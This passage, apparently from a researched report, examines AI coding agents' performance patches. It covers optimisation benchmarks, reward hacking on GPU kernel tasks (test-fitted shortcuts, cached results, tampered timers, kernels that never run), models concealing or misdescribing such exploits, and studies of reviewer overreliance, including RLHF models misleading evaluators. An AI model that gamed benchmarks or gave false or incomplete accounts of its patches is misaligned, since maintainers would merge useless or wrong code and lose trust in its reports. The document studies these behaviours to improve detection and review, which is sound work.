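### Benchmarks that measure agents' patches

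Larger and better-controlled measurements exist, but on tasks that researchers set. *SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) based its tasks on 102 optimisations that experts had already made to three Python libraries for data analysis. Agents received the old code and a description of what to speed up. They could explore the project and run commands, but they saw neither the expert's patch nor the performance tests. The researchers repeated each measurement until it was stable, and counted a difference only if it clearly exceeded the noise.

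The three agents' patches passed the correctness tests in 84–94% of the tasks but had a detectable effect on running time in only 14.7–17.6%. The experts' patches had a detectable effect in 93.1%, partly because the researchers collected tasks where an expert had succeeded. Most of the agents' patches were correct but made no measurable difference to running time, so an agent that described every one of its patches as an optimisation would usually have been wrong.

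Yi, Gay and Leitner (2025), in *Do AI Models Dream of Faster Code?*, found more success with 65 tasks from four Java projects. They gave four models the relevant files and timed the results with benchmarks written by the projects' developers. Most combinations of model and prompt produced significantly faster code than the original, but none did as well as the developers. The comparison favours the developers, because for each task Yi and colleagues used the benchmark setting in which the developer's patch had done best. Individual results varied widely. On one task in Apache Kafka, a developer achieved a 1.28× speed-up by splitting a lock into several, while Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved 8.81× by avoiding the lock in some cases. The models date from 2025, but *JETO-Bench* (2026), a newer set of Java tasks, also reports limited success for agents.

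Scores on two other benchmarks have risen. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) sets 102 optimisation tasks in which a patch must match the expert's speed, and agents at first solved fewer than 5% of them. The GSO team (2025) reported in a winter update that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%. SWE-fficiency measures an agent's speed-up as a fraction of the expert's across 498 tasks, and the first agents scored below 0.23. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* page listed a score of 0.348 for MiniMax M3. The model's own developer reported that score, and the page lists no other model, so it is weak evidence of the best that agents can do.

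These benchmarks score speed and correctness, not explanations. In one of the Java tasks, a developer of Netty, a networking library, had made a queue 1.21 times faster by removing the newest item first instead of the oldest, because the newest is more likely to still be in the processor's cache. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly diagnosed a problem with how threads wait for one another and rewrote the code accordingly. With its slowest patch, the code ran at 0.34 times the original speed. The benchmark recorded the slowdown, but the wrong diagnosis is known only because Yi and colleagues read the patch.

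## Speed-ups that come from exploiting the benchmark, and whether the model says so

A benchmark can reveal a slowdown like DeepSeek-R1's, but it can also record a large gain for a program that is no better than before. This is reward hacking, and optimisation tasks are prone to it because they are scored on running time. The measured time falls when the code does the same work faster, but also when the code skips work that the tests don't check, or when something makes the timer read too low.

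Researchers have documented benchmark exploits mostly on GPU kernel tasks, which usually give a model a program written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and ask for a kernel that returns the same results faster. Models also exploit other optimisation tasks. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* reports a growing number of cases on GSO's tasks. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, the most hackable task in RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks, is to make a training script run faster.

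### How training can reward an exploit

A computer can test and time a kernel without human help, so developers also use these tasks for reinforcement learning. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, gave each kernel that returned the right results the score

S = 0.3 + (time of the PyTorch version) / (time of the kernel),

and gave every other kernel 0. A "kernel" that merely calls the PyTorch version is correct and takes about as long, so it scores about 1.3. An honest attempt with one small bug scores 0.

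In the simpler of their two training methods, the model made 16 attempts at each task, and the training made each attempt more or less likely in future according to

A = (S − mean of the 16 scores) / (standard deviation of the 16 scores).

Suppose 15 attempts fail and one copies the PyTorch version. The mean reward is about 0.08 and the standard deviation about 0.31, so the copy gets an advantage of A ≈ 3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26. Training then pushes the model strongly towards copying, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. Baronio and colleagues often saw a 7-billion-parameter model copy or call the reference code, and they give a similar explanation. When a model is too weak to write correct kernels, the hacked ones are probably the only ones that receive a reward.

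The final method also had the model write a summary of its changes with each kernel, and the summary received the same reward as the kernel. An accurate summary could help with the next attempt, and that attempt's score counted partly towards the current one's. But a false summary of a fast kernel earned the same immediate reward as a true one.

### Skipped work, stored results and misled timers

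Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in *KernelBench-Verified*. The largest speed-up they found was 374×, by GPT-5.5 on ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. KernelBench tests ReLU on random numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output is the same as the input. GPT-5.5's code returned the input unchanged if it was exactly the size used in the test, and ran a proper kernel for any other size. The shortcut failed when Zhang and colleagues made the inputs negative.

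Skipping work can also be legitimate. In three KernelBench tasks, the correct output is mathematically always zero. GPT-5.5 wrote code that just returned zeros, which was correct for every input and up to 235 times faster than the original. Zhang and colleagues dropped these tasks because they don't test kernel-writing ability, but a description that said "the output is always zero, so this returns zero" would have been true.

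Code can also appear faster than it is by returning stored results. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 optimise three kernels used in large language models. In early runs on one of them, the reported speed-up sometimes exceeded 1,000× because the benchmark reused the same input objects on every timed run and the code returned its stored first output. Luo and colleagues then banned such storage in the agents' instructions. The final kernel was about 93 times faster than the plain PyTorch version, and in a contest's official evaluation it was 1.71 times faster than an existing optimised kernel.

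A very large speed-up can still be genuine. For another of the three kernels, Luo and colleagues report a speed-up of 1,101× as genuine. This kernel picks the 2,048 highest-scoring positions in a text. If the text has no more than 2,048 positions, the answer is all of them, so the kernel doesn't need to compute any scores. That was the case in 69 of the 128 test workloads, but the PyTorch version computes the scores anyway. Unlike the ReLU shortcut, this shortcut checks the condition that makes it valid.

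In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) sort the exploits they saw into three families. In the first, code moved work to places the timer didn't cover. In the second, code computed the answer during the correctness check and returned a stored copy during timing. In the third, code manipulated the environment, for example by replacing the functions that read the clock. Lin and colleagues also put reduced numerical precision in the third family, but they accept it where results stay within tight limits.

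The exploits in Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, don't make anything faster. They make it look as if the model has written a kernel when PyTorch is still doing the work. A correct kernel that was only as fast as the baseline earned about half the maximum reward, so this could pay. Tehrani and colleagues list six kinds:

- The code calls the original operation and has no kernel of its own.
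- A kernel copies the finished result without changing it.
- A kernel does arithmetic with no effect, such as adding zero.
- A kernel runs, but the program ignores its output.
- The optimised branch never runs, because its condition is never met.
- The code defines a kernel but never calls it.

Names and comments in such code can describe work that it doesn't do. Tehrani and colleagues print an example of a branch that never runs, where the unused function has "optimized" in its name. If the patch were described as "adds an optimised attention kernel", a reviewer who checked the description only against the names in the code would accept it. As with the wavesurfer.js patch, the reviewer has to follow the logic to see that the new code has no effect.

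### How often it happens

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that changed the tests or the scoring code, or found the answer the grader was checking their work against. METR had tested its tasks on people and models beforehand to make the instructions clear and cheating difficult. In METR's "Optimize a Kernel" task, the hacks included overwriting the grader's timer and copying its answer. The table compares METR's rate with those from two of the kernel papers.

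| Source | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Runs of one kernel task that involved reward hacking | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Lin and colleagues | Submissions by optimising agents that the evaluation flagged as reward hacking | 14.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tasks on which at least one of seven models wrote a kernel that passed the usual test but failed on altered inputs | 35 of 250 (14%) |
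| Zhang and colleagues | Kernels still faster than PyTorch after stricter tests that two model judges and a manual review classed as hacks | 4 of 453 (0.9%) |

These rates have different denominators, so they don't show which models hack more. METR had only 24 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 45%. Lin and colleagues count flags, some of them raised by a language model that read the code, so their figure may include false alarms and will leave out undetected exploits. The 0.9% is low partly because the stricter tests had already removed the obvious cases. None of these rates applies to pull requests, because an agent that opens one usually has no fixed grader to exploit, though it can still fit its patch to the benchmark it reports.

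Much of the false speed in KernelBench came from a weak baseline rather than from exploits. The usual baseline left out a one-line PyTorch setting that speeds up matrix multiplication on modern GPUs. GPT-5.5's correct kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch under the usual rules, but only 0.88 times as fast under Zhang and colleagues' rules. On tasks that chain several operations, a fairer baseline alone cut the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the altered inputs lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. For single operations the altered inputs mattered more, cutting the average from 1.37 to 1.17.

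An honest agent could therefore have reported "1.67 times faster than PyTorch", backed by a correct benchmark, and still misled anyone who had the faster setting switched on. The description needs to say how the baseline was configured as well as name it.

### A shortcut or a bug

Code can fail a stricter test without having exploited the weaker one. Zhang and colleagues ran each kernel on the original inputs and on those inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. One GPT-5.5 kernel calculated a variance with the same kind of one-pass formula that caused problems in numbagg. It was accurate on numbers between 0 and 1, but its output was off by as much as 0.236 when the inputs were three times larger. Programmers also use this formula to avoid a second pass through the data, so the error is better described as a bug than an exploit.

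The audit of the 453 remaining kernels shows how hard the distinction is to make. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each read the original program, the new code and its measured speed and memory ratios. Both flagged the same six kernels, but Claude alone flagged another eight and GPT-5.5 alone another 34. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the six manually, kept four as hacks and cleared two that were written for a fixed size, which is normal practice in kernels. They describe the eight that only Claude flagged as incorrect simplifications whose errors were too small for the tests to catch. By their account, then, at least 12 of the 453 kernels didn't compute what the task asked for.

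One of the four hacks, a kernel by Kimi K2.6, looks more like an ordinary mistake. It averages about a billion numbers, each of which depends on a target value. The original program matches the targets to the columns of a table, but the kernel matches them to the rows. With random data, the average comes out almost the same, which is why the kernel passed. Zhang and colleagues call this a bug in one place and a genuine hack in another, where they say that the model exploited its knowledge that the inputs were positive. The code doesn't fit that explanation well.

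Another kernel, by GPT-5.5, computes running products along rows of 32,768 numbers and stops when a product reaches zero. The test inputs are mostly so small that this happens within about 150 steps. Multiplying zero by any ordinary number gives zero, so stopping early is safe except for special values such as infinity, as GPT-5.5's verdict noted. Claude's verdict was that the kernel would give wrong results on inputs whose products never reach zero, which is incorrect because the kernel never stops early on those inputs. A more serious problem is that the 4.3× speed-up depends on the products reaching zero early. The correctness claim would need a small qualification, and the speed claim would need a description of the inputs.

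Zhang and colleagues then removed the test inputs from the prompts for the four tasks, and the models wrote kernels without these flaws. Removing the inputs is a useful precaution, but the result is weak evidence that the models had exploited them before, because a model can write different code when it gets the same prompt twice.

### What the models said about their exploits

These experiments show that some speed-ups are false, but not that the models explained them falsely. The two judges in the audit saw code and measured ratios, but no text in which the model described its own work. Tehrani and colleagues define their six kinds by what the code does, and Lin and colleagues do the same for their three families. Luo and colleagues explain how the stored outputs produced the impossible figures, but don't report what the agents wrote about them. The ReLU kernel could have come with the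 honest description "returns the input unchanged at the test's size, because the test inputs are positive", and still nobody should merge it.

Models sometimes disclose that they exploited the benchmark. METR's report includes a passage, apparently written by a model, about a task in which the model's program had to generate solutions to coding problems. The passage says that a replacement for the real evaluator makes every solution pass, that the program's own generator is trivial, and that the resulting accuracy is always 1.0. That is enough for a reader to reject the work. But the passage reads like working notes, and the same model might have left all this out of a description meant for a reviewer.

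GPT-6 Astra was less open in OpenAI's tests, where it often described such workarounds in its reasoning as normal modularisation. Neither example shows how often patch descriptions conceal exploits. To measure that, researchers would have to save each patch with its description, establish independently which patches were exploits, and check whether the descriptions disclosed them.

### Error, omission and knowing misstatement

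A description that fails to disclose an exploit can be wrong in different ways, and each needs its own evidence. Suppose an agent submits the ReLU kernel with the text "computes ReLU correctly for all inputs, 374 times faster". Running the kernel once on negative numbers would show that this claim is false, but not whether the agent had any reason to know it was.

A false explanation is an error if the agent had no information that contradicted it. The row-and-column mix-up is probably an error of this kind. An agent that ran the supplied tests on that kernel would have seen them pass, and could have reported in good faith that the results were right. A complete log with no failed test, contrary measurement or remark about the flaw would support this reading.

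In an omission, every sentence is true but the explanation leaves out something the reader needed. "Adds a fast path for inputs of the benchmark's size" is true of the ReLU kernel, but doesn't mention that the path ignores negative numbers. In a milder case, Baronio and colleagues' model sometimes handled tasks that chain several operations by combining only the easy ones and leaving the compute-heavy one to PyTorch. "Combines two operations into one kernel" would describe that code accurately, but would omit that the compute-heavy operation still runs in PyTorch. To establish an omission, a reviewer needs the text, the missing fact and a reason why that fact would have changed the decision. The reviewer needs to show intent only to call the omission concealment.

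Rules can make omissions easier to spot. Luo and colleagues required their agents to report the speed with the cache empty and with it filled whenever a gain depended on a legitimate cache. A reader who knows that rule will notice if either figure is missing.

A knowing misstatement takes the most evidence to establish, because the text must be false and the agent must have had information showing this when it wrote the text. "Knowing" can refer to what the record contains, which avoids the need for a theory of what the model believes. One example is a description that reports a twofold speed-up when the log shows that the patched code ran slower than the original. Another is a description that says the code is correct for all inputs after the model noted the failure on negative numbers in its reasoning text. If the reasoning text doesn't mention the failure, that is only weak evidence that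 the model was unaware of it, since models often leave out what influenced their answers.

Zhang and colleagues consider the ReLU shortcut deliberate because it applies only at the exact size used in the test. Kernels are often written for a known size, and the prompt had given the size, so the size check alone doesn't show that the model was exploiting the test. But the input's size doesn't determine whether its numbers are positive, and a programmer who wanted a safe shortcut would have checked the signs. This is good evidence that the code was fitted to the test, though the model still omitted an explanation rather than giving a false one.

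Process claims are the easiest to classify because an agent's commands leave a record. If an agent writes "all tests pass" and its log shows a failure or no test run, the claim contradicts information the agent had. The profiles from the Blender add-on, which compared the program with itself, are harder to judge. Without the log, we can't tell whether the agent forgot to switch branches or saw that both profiles came from the same code and presented them anyway.

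## Whether explanations make reviewers less careful

A false explanation does little harm if the reviewer checks it before merging, but a fluent one may lead the reviewer to skip the check. Someone who reads that a patch to `unique()` removes a quadratic scan, makes the function five times faster and passes the test suite may feel that the patch has already been verified, and merge it without trying a list of lists. Researchers call it overreliance when a person accepts a machine's incorrect output. But the same explanation also includes a workload and a condition on the inputs, which a careful reviewer can use to choose what to test.

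### Experiments with explained advice

Many earlier studies found that people make better decisions when a model explains its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the model in those studies was more accurate than the people. Anything that made people follow it more often would have raised their scores, whether or not they understood the explanation. Bansal, Wu and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate.

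In one study, 1,626 crowd workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a preparation book for the American law school admission test. Some had no help, some saw a model's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the answer. For the logic questions, it was an argument of one or two sentences. One of the researchers prepared these arguments and defended wrong answers in the same tone as right ones, so this task is the closest to reviewing a pull request with a confident description.

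Workers were more accurate when they saw the model's answer and confidence. On the beer reviews, workers alone got 82% right, the model got 84%, and workers who saw its answers got 89%. Workers who also saw an explanation got 88%, and explanations made no significant overall difference on any of the three tasks. Explanations made workers more accurate when the model was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions they made workers less accurate when it was wrong.

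The book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving accuracy by about 5% even when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect the model's mistakes on this task were easy to spot. The workers learned after every answer whether they had been right, so a few obvious mistakes could have made them wary. Maintainers seldom get this feedback, because a merged patch that saves no time usually causes no visible failure.

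One kind of explanation also highlighted the words that supported the opposite answer. In a pilot study, wrong advice swayed workers less when it came with this kind of explanation. In the main study, workers who saw highlights for both answers whenever the model was unsure agreed with it less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. The nearest equivalent in a PR is a statement of drawbacks, which the Linux kernel's guide requires. It might make reviewers less likely to agree without improving their decisions.

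*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that overreliance is a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier. Across the paper's experiments, 731 participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

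In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares and took a lot of effort to solve unaided, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. (The estimated reduction was 1.74, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 2.76, on the statistical model's scale, not in percentage points.) Other participants got the same information as written directions, such as "left, left, up", but this did not reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation.

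People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. In an exploratory test, the path turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion.

Most prose in a PR description is like the written directions in the mazes, because the reader has to trace the code to check a claim such as that a scan's total time grows with the square of the list's length. A command that builds both versions and prints both times is more like the highlighted path. Every wrong suggestion in the mazes came with an explanation that exposed it, but "median of 20 runs" looks the same whether the author ran the benchmark 20 times or never. The maze results are therefore encouraging for speed claims that come with a runnable benchmark, but they are little evidence about process claims that come without a log.

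### Careful reviewers can still be wrong

The participants in the maze experiments went wrong mainly by not checking. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that people who do check can also become worse at catching mistakes. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Wen and colleagues asked ten students with Python experience to judge programs that a model had written before and after RLHF. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests.

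The researchers based the reward on how their evaluators checked programs. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so during training a program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. After training, the model solved hardly any more problems, but the evaluators' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points. On problems the model got wrong both times, they accepted 29.6% of the programs written before training and 47.9% of those written after it.

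The students put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 on the others, and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the students' tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the students tried but only 26.8% of the problem's full set, compared with 58.3% for the program from before training.

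These programs came without explanations, so the result concerns misleading code. In the other half of the study, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge the model's answer to a question about a long passage, and each answer came with an argument. Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the model with different rewards. Training raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted from 41.0% to 65.1% for one version and from 46.7% to 70.2% for the other. The trained models gave more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics that the researchers describe as fabricated.

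An invented benchmark table could work the same way. But no group in this experiment saw the answers without the arguments, so the study can't show how much the arguments contributed. The models also had only 7 billion parameters and were older than today's coding agents. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, they misled people far less often. This suggests the danger comes from rewarding whatever a hurried evaluator approves. A developer who trained an agent to get its PRs merged would create a similar incentive.

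None of these three studies showed people a pull request. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) is closer to code review, though its reviewers were models. Each of its experiments used five Python functions with one planted bug per function. The reviewers always found the bug in some functions and never found it in others. They did badly when the code looked normal and its logic was sound but it broke an unstated convention. Five functions are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they illustrate how a written statement can help, since a reviewer who has read "items must be hashable" can check the callers against it.

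### What maintainers did

In the survey of performance fixes by Qi and colleagues, people mostly merged or rejected fixes without visible discussion. Projects merged 57% of the 1,105 fixes that had been closed by the end of the survey, about half of them within an hour. Many of these merges had little or no outside review, because people who use Codex, Cursor or Claude Code usually open the PR from their own account and merge it themselves. Of the 306 fixes merged by the person who opened the PR, 209 were merged within an hour, and 97% of those 209 have no comment from a person. When fixes were rejected, nobody stated a reason in 61% of the threads, and someone asked for a measurement in only 3%.

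Overall, fixes with longer descriptions or more numbers seem to be merged less often, the opposite of what one would expect if impressive descriptions made maintainers less careful. The median description has 97 words for merged fixes and 271 for rejected ones. This difference comes from the agents' templates. Projects merged 73% of the fixes by Codex, which writes short descriptions, but only 50% of those by Copilot and 30% of those by Devin, which write much longer ones. For each of these three agents, the descriptions of merged and rejected fixes did not differ detectably in length or in how often they contained a numeric claim.

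Two Copilot fixes show how little the form of a description can matter. Their descriptions have 477 and 480 words, and each has 7 headings and 15 bullet points. The first project's owner merged its fix after 18 minutes, while the second fix was closed after seven days without a reply. The first project had merged 7 of its 8 other closed agent PRs, and the second had merged 2 of 14. In the survey's strongest pattern, projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent PRs merged 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged more than 90% merged 84%.

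This is evidence against a simple effect of length or numbers, but it doesn't rule out that explanations make reviewers less careful. Length is a poor measure of how convincing a text is. A number may also reassure one maintainer and lead another to ask for the benchmark, and the two effects would then cancel out. The survey had no comparison group of fixes without descriptions, so it can't show whether maintainers would have checked the code more carefully on its own.

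Qi and colleagues also compared descriptions in 40 pairs, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same project. These were the 80 descriptions that Claude Opus read for overclaiming. Without being told the outcomes, Claude chose which fix in each pair it would merge, and in 33 pairs it chose the one that had been merged. Of the 21 descriptions it rated as overclaiming, 14 belonged to rejected fixes and 7 to merged ones. If maintainers noticed the same overclaiming, it may have hurt a fix's chances of being merged.

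A difference of 14 to 7 could be due to chance. Claude read the code along with the descriptions, so a poor patch may have made its description look worse. Some merged patches had presumably improved during review, and some of these public PRs may have been in Claude's training data. Qi and colleagues treat the result as evidence that a careful reader could see a difference, but don't claim that maintainers read this carefully.

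The same change sometimes fared differently when someone else submitted it. In crewAI, a framework for building agents, Devin proposed deleting two lines that, according to its description, put tool results into the model's prompt twice. The only response was an automated review posted from a maintainer's account, and Devin closed the PR for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved that PR after seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later. The two descriptions may have differed, and one case can't establish a cause, but Devin's PR evidently got little attention despite its explanation.

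### Descriptions that did not match the code

Gong and colleagues offer what looks like stronger evidence that reviewers notice bad descriptions, though the results for individual agents weaken it. Projects merged 28.3% of the PRs whose text the study's score had flagged as a mismatch, and 80.0% of the others. If fluent text simply made reviewers less careful, the two groups should have had about the same merge rate.

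| Agent | Flagged PRs | Merged, if flagged | Merged, if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 234 | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Codex | 128 | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Cursor | 31 | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Devin | 11 | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 | 50.0% | 69.3% |

More than half of the flagged PRs are Copilot's, and projects merged only 8 of those 234. Many of them may have been plans that Copilot never carried out, and a maintainer has no reason to merge an empty diff, regardless of its description. Without Copilot, projects merged 107 of the 172 flagged PRs, or 62%. If they had merged each agent's flagged PRs at the same rate as its other PRs, the figure would have been about 83%. The remaining gap of about 20 points comes mostly from Codex. In Gong and colleagues' regression, mismatched PRs also had lower acceptance rates after controlling for agent, task type and size of change.

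The flagged PRs that were merged took longer, with a mean of 55.8 hours compared with 16.0 for the others. A few very slow cases account for much of the difference, because the averages for the separate agents, which cover 112 of the 115 merged PRs, combine to about 34 hours. There is also no sign that reviewers questioned the mismatched texts more. Flagged PRs received an average of 0.42 reviews and 0.37 comments, compared with 0.74 and 0.64 for the others.

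So projects mostly reject PRs whose descriptions plainly don't fit the change. But the score can't detect a false speed-up, so a performance patch that claims one in an otherwise fitting description would count among the 80.0%. The result is therefore weak evidence of how projects treat such patches.

### Three maintainers and three explanations

Individual cases at least show what a reviewer did with a particular claim. The three below come from Qi and colleagues' survey.

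The wavesurfer.js fix fails to stop the program recomputing a sound's frequencies. The project's owner opened the PR through Codex and merged it four minutes later, with no review or comment. Four minutes is long enough to read 19 lines, so the owner may have read the code. The description also made the fix easy to check by zooming twice and seeing whether the program recomputed the frequencies. Either the owner didn't try this or the result wasn't visible on the screen. The case shows that a clear, testable explanation doesn't ensure that anyone runs the test. It doesn't show that the explanation caused the lapse, because the owner might have merged the same code just as quickly with no description.

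In the Skyrim graphics add-on, Copilot's caching patch added 123 lines across ten files. Its description apparently gave the number of calls it would save, more than 50 per frame, but no measurement of time. A reviewer asked how much this would help in practice, and Copilot conceded that it had overstated the gains. The reviewer then asked the project's owner whether there was any evidence that this was a "hot path", meaning code that takes a noticeable share of the running time. By Amdahl's law, saving 50 calls per frame saves almost no time if those calls take up a tiny part of each frame.

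The reviewer's doubts were reasonable, but Copilot's concession is weak evidence that they were right. Nobody had timed the patch before Copilot conceded, and models can shift their answers towards what the other person seems to believe, as GPT-6 Astra did with patients' opinions. If the reviewer had praised the patch, Copilot might have defended its first estimate. The exchange did show that no measurement supported the original claim, which was reason enough not to add 123 lines of code. The project accepted another Copilot optimisation, which added 7 lines and deleted 6 so that the code for dragging an overlay ran only when an overlay was visible.

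Thoth is a more encouraging case. The project uses OpenTelemetry, a toolkit for recording what a program does, which takes time to load. Copilot postponed the loading until the program received its first INIT command. According to the PR description, this cut the module's loading time from about 170 ms to 13 ms. The maintainer replied that "there is always an INIT". Every session would therefore still spend the 157 ms, only later. The PR closed 2.2 hours after it opened.

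The figures may well have been correct for loading the module, where the speed-up ratio was about 13, but over a whole session the ratio would have been close to 1. The maintainer could see from the description what the patch postponed and until when, and could therefore reject the claim from knowledge of the program, without running anything. "Improves start-up time by 92%" would have been just as true and much harder to dispute. But the explanation was useful only because the maintainer knew how sessions begin, and a reviewer new to the project could have found the same figures persuasive.

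These cases fit the maze experiments fairly well. An explanation helps when it makes checking easy for someone who has a reason to check. The Thoth maintainer needed only one fact, which he already knew. The Skyrim reviewer only had to ask a question, and if he didn't, he would have a large patch to maintain. The owner of wavesurfer.js had less reason to check, since the patch was small and he had commissioned it himself, and checking required opening the program.

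### An experiment on performance patches

To find out whether descriptions lull reviewers, researchers would have to show the same patches to different people with and without them. Let G₀ be the share of sound patches that reviewers accept when they see only the code, and F₀ the share of faulty ones. Let G₁ and F₁ be the same shares when they also see a description. The description helps reviewers tell sound patches from faulty ones to the extent that

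(G₁ − G₀) − (F₁ − F₀)

is above zero. Suppose a description raises acceptance of sound patches from 70% to 80% and of faulty ones from 30% to 40%. The difference is zero, and if half the patches are faulty, reviewers are right 70% of the time in both conditions. They have become more agreeable and no better at judging, which is roughly what Bansal and colleagues found. The project would be worse off if a bad merge costs more than a missed improvement.

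The re-runs by Qi and colleagues and by other groups have already produced patches with known effects. Researchers could show these patches to reviewers, randomly assigning each reviewer to one of four conditions: no description, an accurate description, a fluent description with a false speed claim, or the same false claim with a single command that measures both versions of the code. The last condition would test whether easy checking is what matters, as in the mazes. If it is, reviewers should catch the false claim more often when they have the command. Researchers should also pay some reviewers a bonus for correct verdicts, since a maintainer who has to live with the code has more at stake than a paid volunteer.

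The researchers should record which checks reviewers run as well as what they decide. If a false description leads people to accept more faulty patches and run fewer checks, it has made them less careful. If they accept more faulty patches but check just as much, the problem is more like the one in Wen and colleagues' study, where people looked in the wrong places. If they accept fewer faulty patches than people who saw only the code, the false description helped by giving them a claim to disprove.

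Experiments should use separate patches to test omissions and false statements. The binary search in java-util was faster on large maps, but it missed keys stored in descending order, and its description didn't mention this. A reviewer who reads that lookups are faster may spend the available time confirming the speed and never think about the order of the keys. Descriptions may well help reviewers catch false statements but make them worse at noticing what the text leaves out. If so, an experiment that used only false statements would make descriptions look safer than they are.

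The study would have to be larger than Wen and colleagues' group of ten programmers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 48% in the share of faulty patches accepted, about the size of the effect they found, it would need about 110 independent verdicts on faulty patches per condition. To detect a rise from 30% to 40%, it would need about 350 per condition. Verdicts by the same reviewer are not fully independent, so the real numbers would be higher.

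## Checking correctness claims with tests and proofs

A reviewer can use a patch's description as a list of things to try, and can check, without timing anything, its claims about what changed and whether the code is correct.

### Is the stated edit there, and does it run?

The easiest check is to find the lines of the diff that make each edit the description mentions. In cosh and softmaple, this would have shown that described edits were missing. The reviewer can also look for the sentence that covers each changed line. This exposes omissions, such as batched database writes in a patch whose description says "only `unique()` changes". If the project compiles to a file, the reviewer can compare the builds from before and after the patch. Softmaple's were identical, so the patch could not have made the product faster. A difference between builds proves less, since some builds contain a timestamp.

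An edit can also appear in the diff but never run. Coverage tools record which lines a program executes. In wavesurfer.js, a reviewer who zoomed twice with one running should have seen that the code for reusing stored frequencies never ran on decoded audio. A PR's own tests often don't run all of the changed code. They executed every changed line that mattered for performance in only 10 of the 30 merged fixes that Qi and colleagues re-ran.

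Several groups have tried to automatically compare PR descriptions with diffs. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) finds that agents' descriptions are usually close in meaning to their diffs, and suggests flagging PRs where the similarity is unusually low. Gong and colleagues tested a similar idea with an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. It caught 79% of the mismatches in their 600 labelled PRs, compared with 55% for their own score. But only about one in twelve of its flags was correct, and it flagged 60% of the full dataset.

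A language model that reads both texts does better. For *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 falsify many of the messages in a set of real commits, for example by naming the wrong file, writing "remove" for "add" or changing the stated purpose. Six open-weight models then judged 52,127 pairs of message and diff, of which 38% were mismatched. On average, the models caught 86% of the mismatches but accepted only 64% of the accurate messages. Wrong file paths and components were easier to catch than wrong purposes. The mechanism claim resembles a purpose more than a file path, so a false one would probably be among the harder mismatches to catch.

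False alarms would be a bigger problem in real projects, where mismatches are rarer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 PRs are mismatched. The average model would flag 43 of them, along with about 344 of the 950 accurate ones, so about one flag in nine would be right. The most cautious set-up, Kimi K2 prompted to reason step by step, would flag 39 mismatched PRs and 72 accurate ones. Its flags are reliable enough for deciding where a reviewer should look, but not for rejecting PRs automatically.

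### Running both versions on the same inputs

Differential testing means running two versions of a program on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. It suits performance patches because the unpatched code provides the expected outputs. A single input on which the versions disagree refutes the claim that results are unchanged, but agreement on any number of inputs does not prove it.

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how much differential fuzzing adds to ordinary tests. They asked six models, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o, to make short Python programs faster or simpler, and to return the code unchanged if they couldn't improve it safely. They ran each rewrite and its original on 1,000 or 2,000 inputs generated automatically by a fuzzer. Of the 3,538 rewrites they could analyse,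 933 (26%) gave a different output from the original on at least one input. The rate was about the same whether the models were asked for speed or simplicity.

The programs' existing tests missed 202 of those 933. If all the other rewrites pass the tests, about 7% of the rewrites that pass are wrong. More tests didn't help much. The tests missed 22% of the faulty rewrites in the problem set with 21 tests per problem, and 21% in the one with about 8. The 26% is weak evidence about agents' PRs today, because these models are well behind current ones and the programs are exercises. Some rewrites will probably still pass the tests without matching the original, because that depends on the tests as well as the model.

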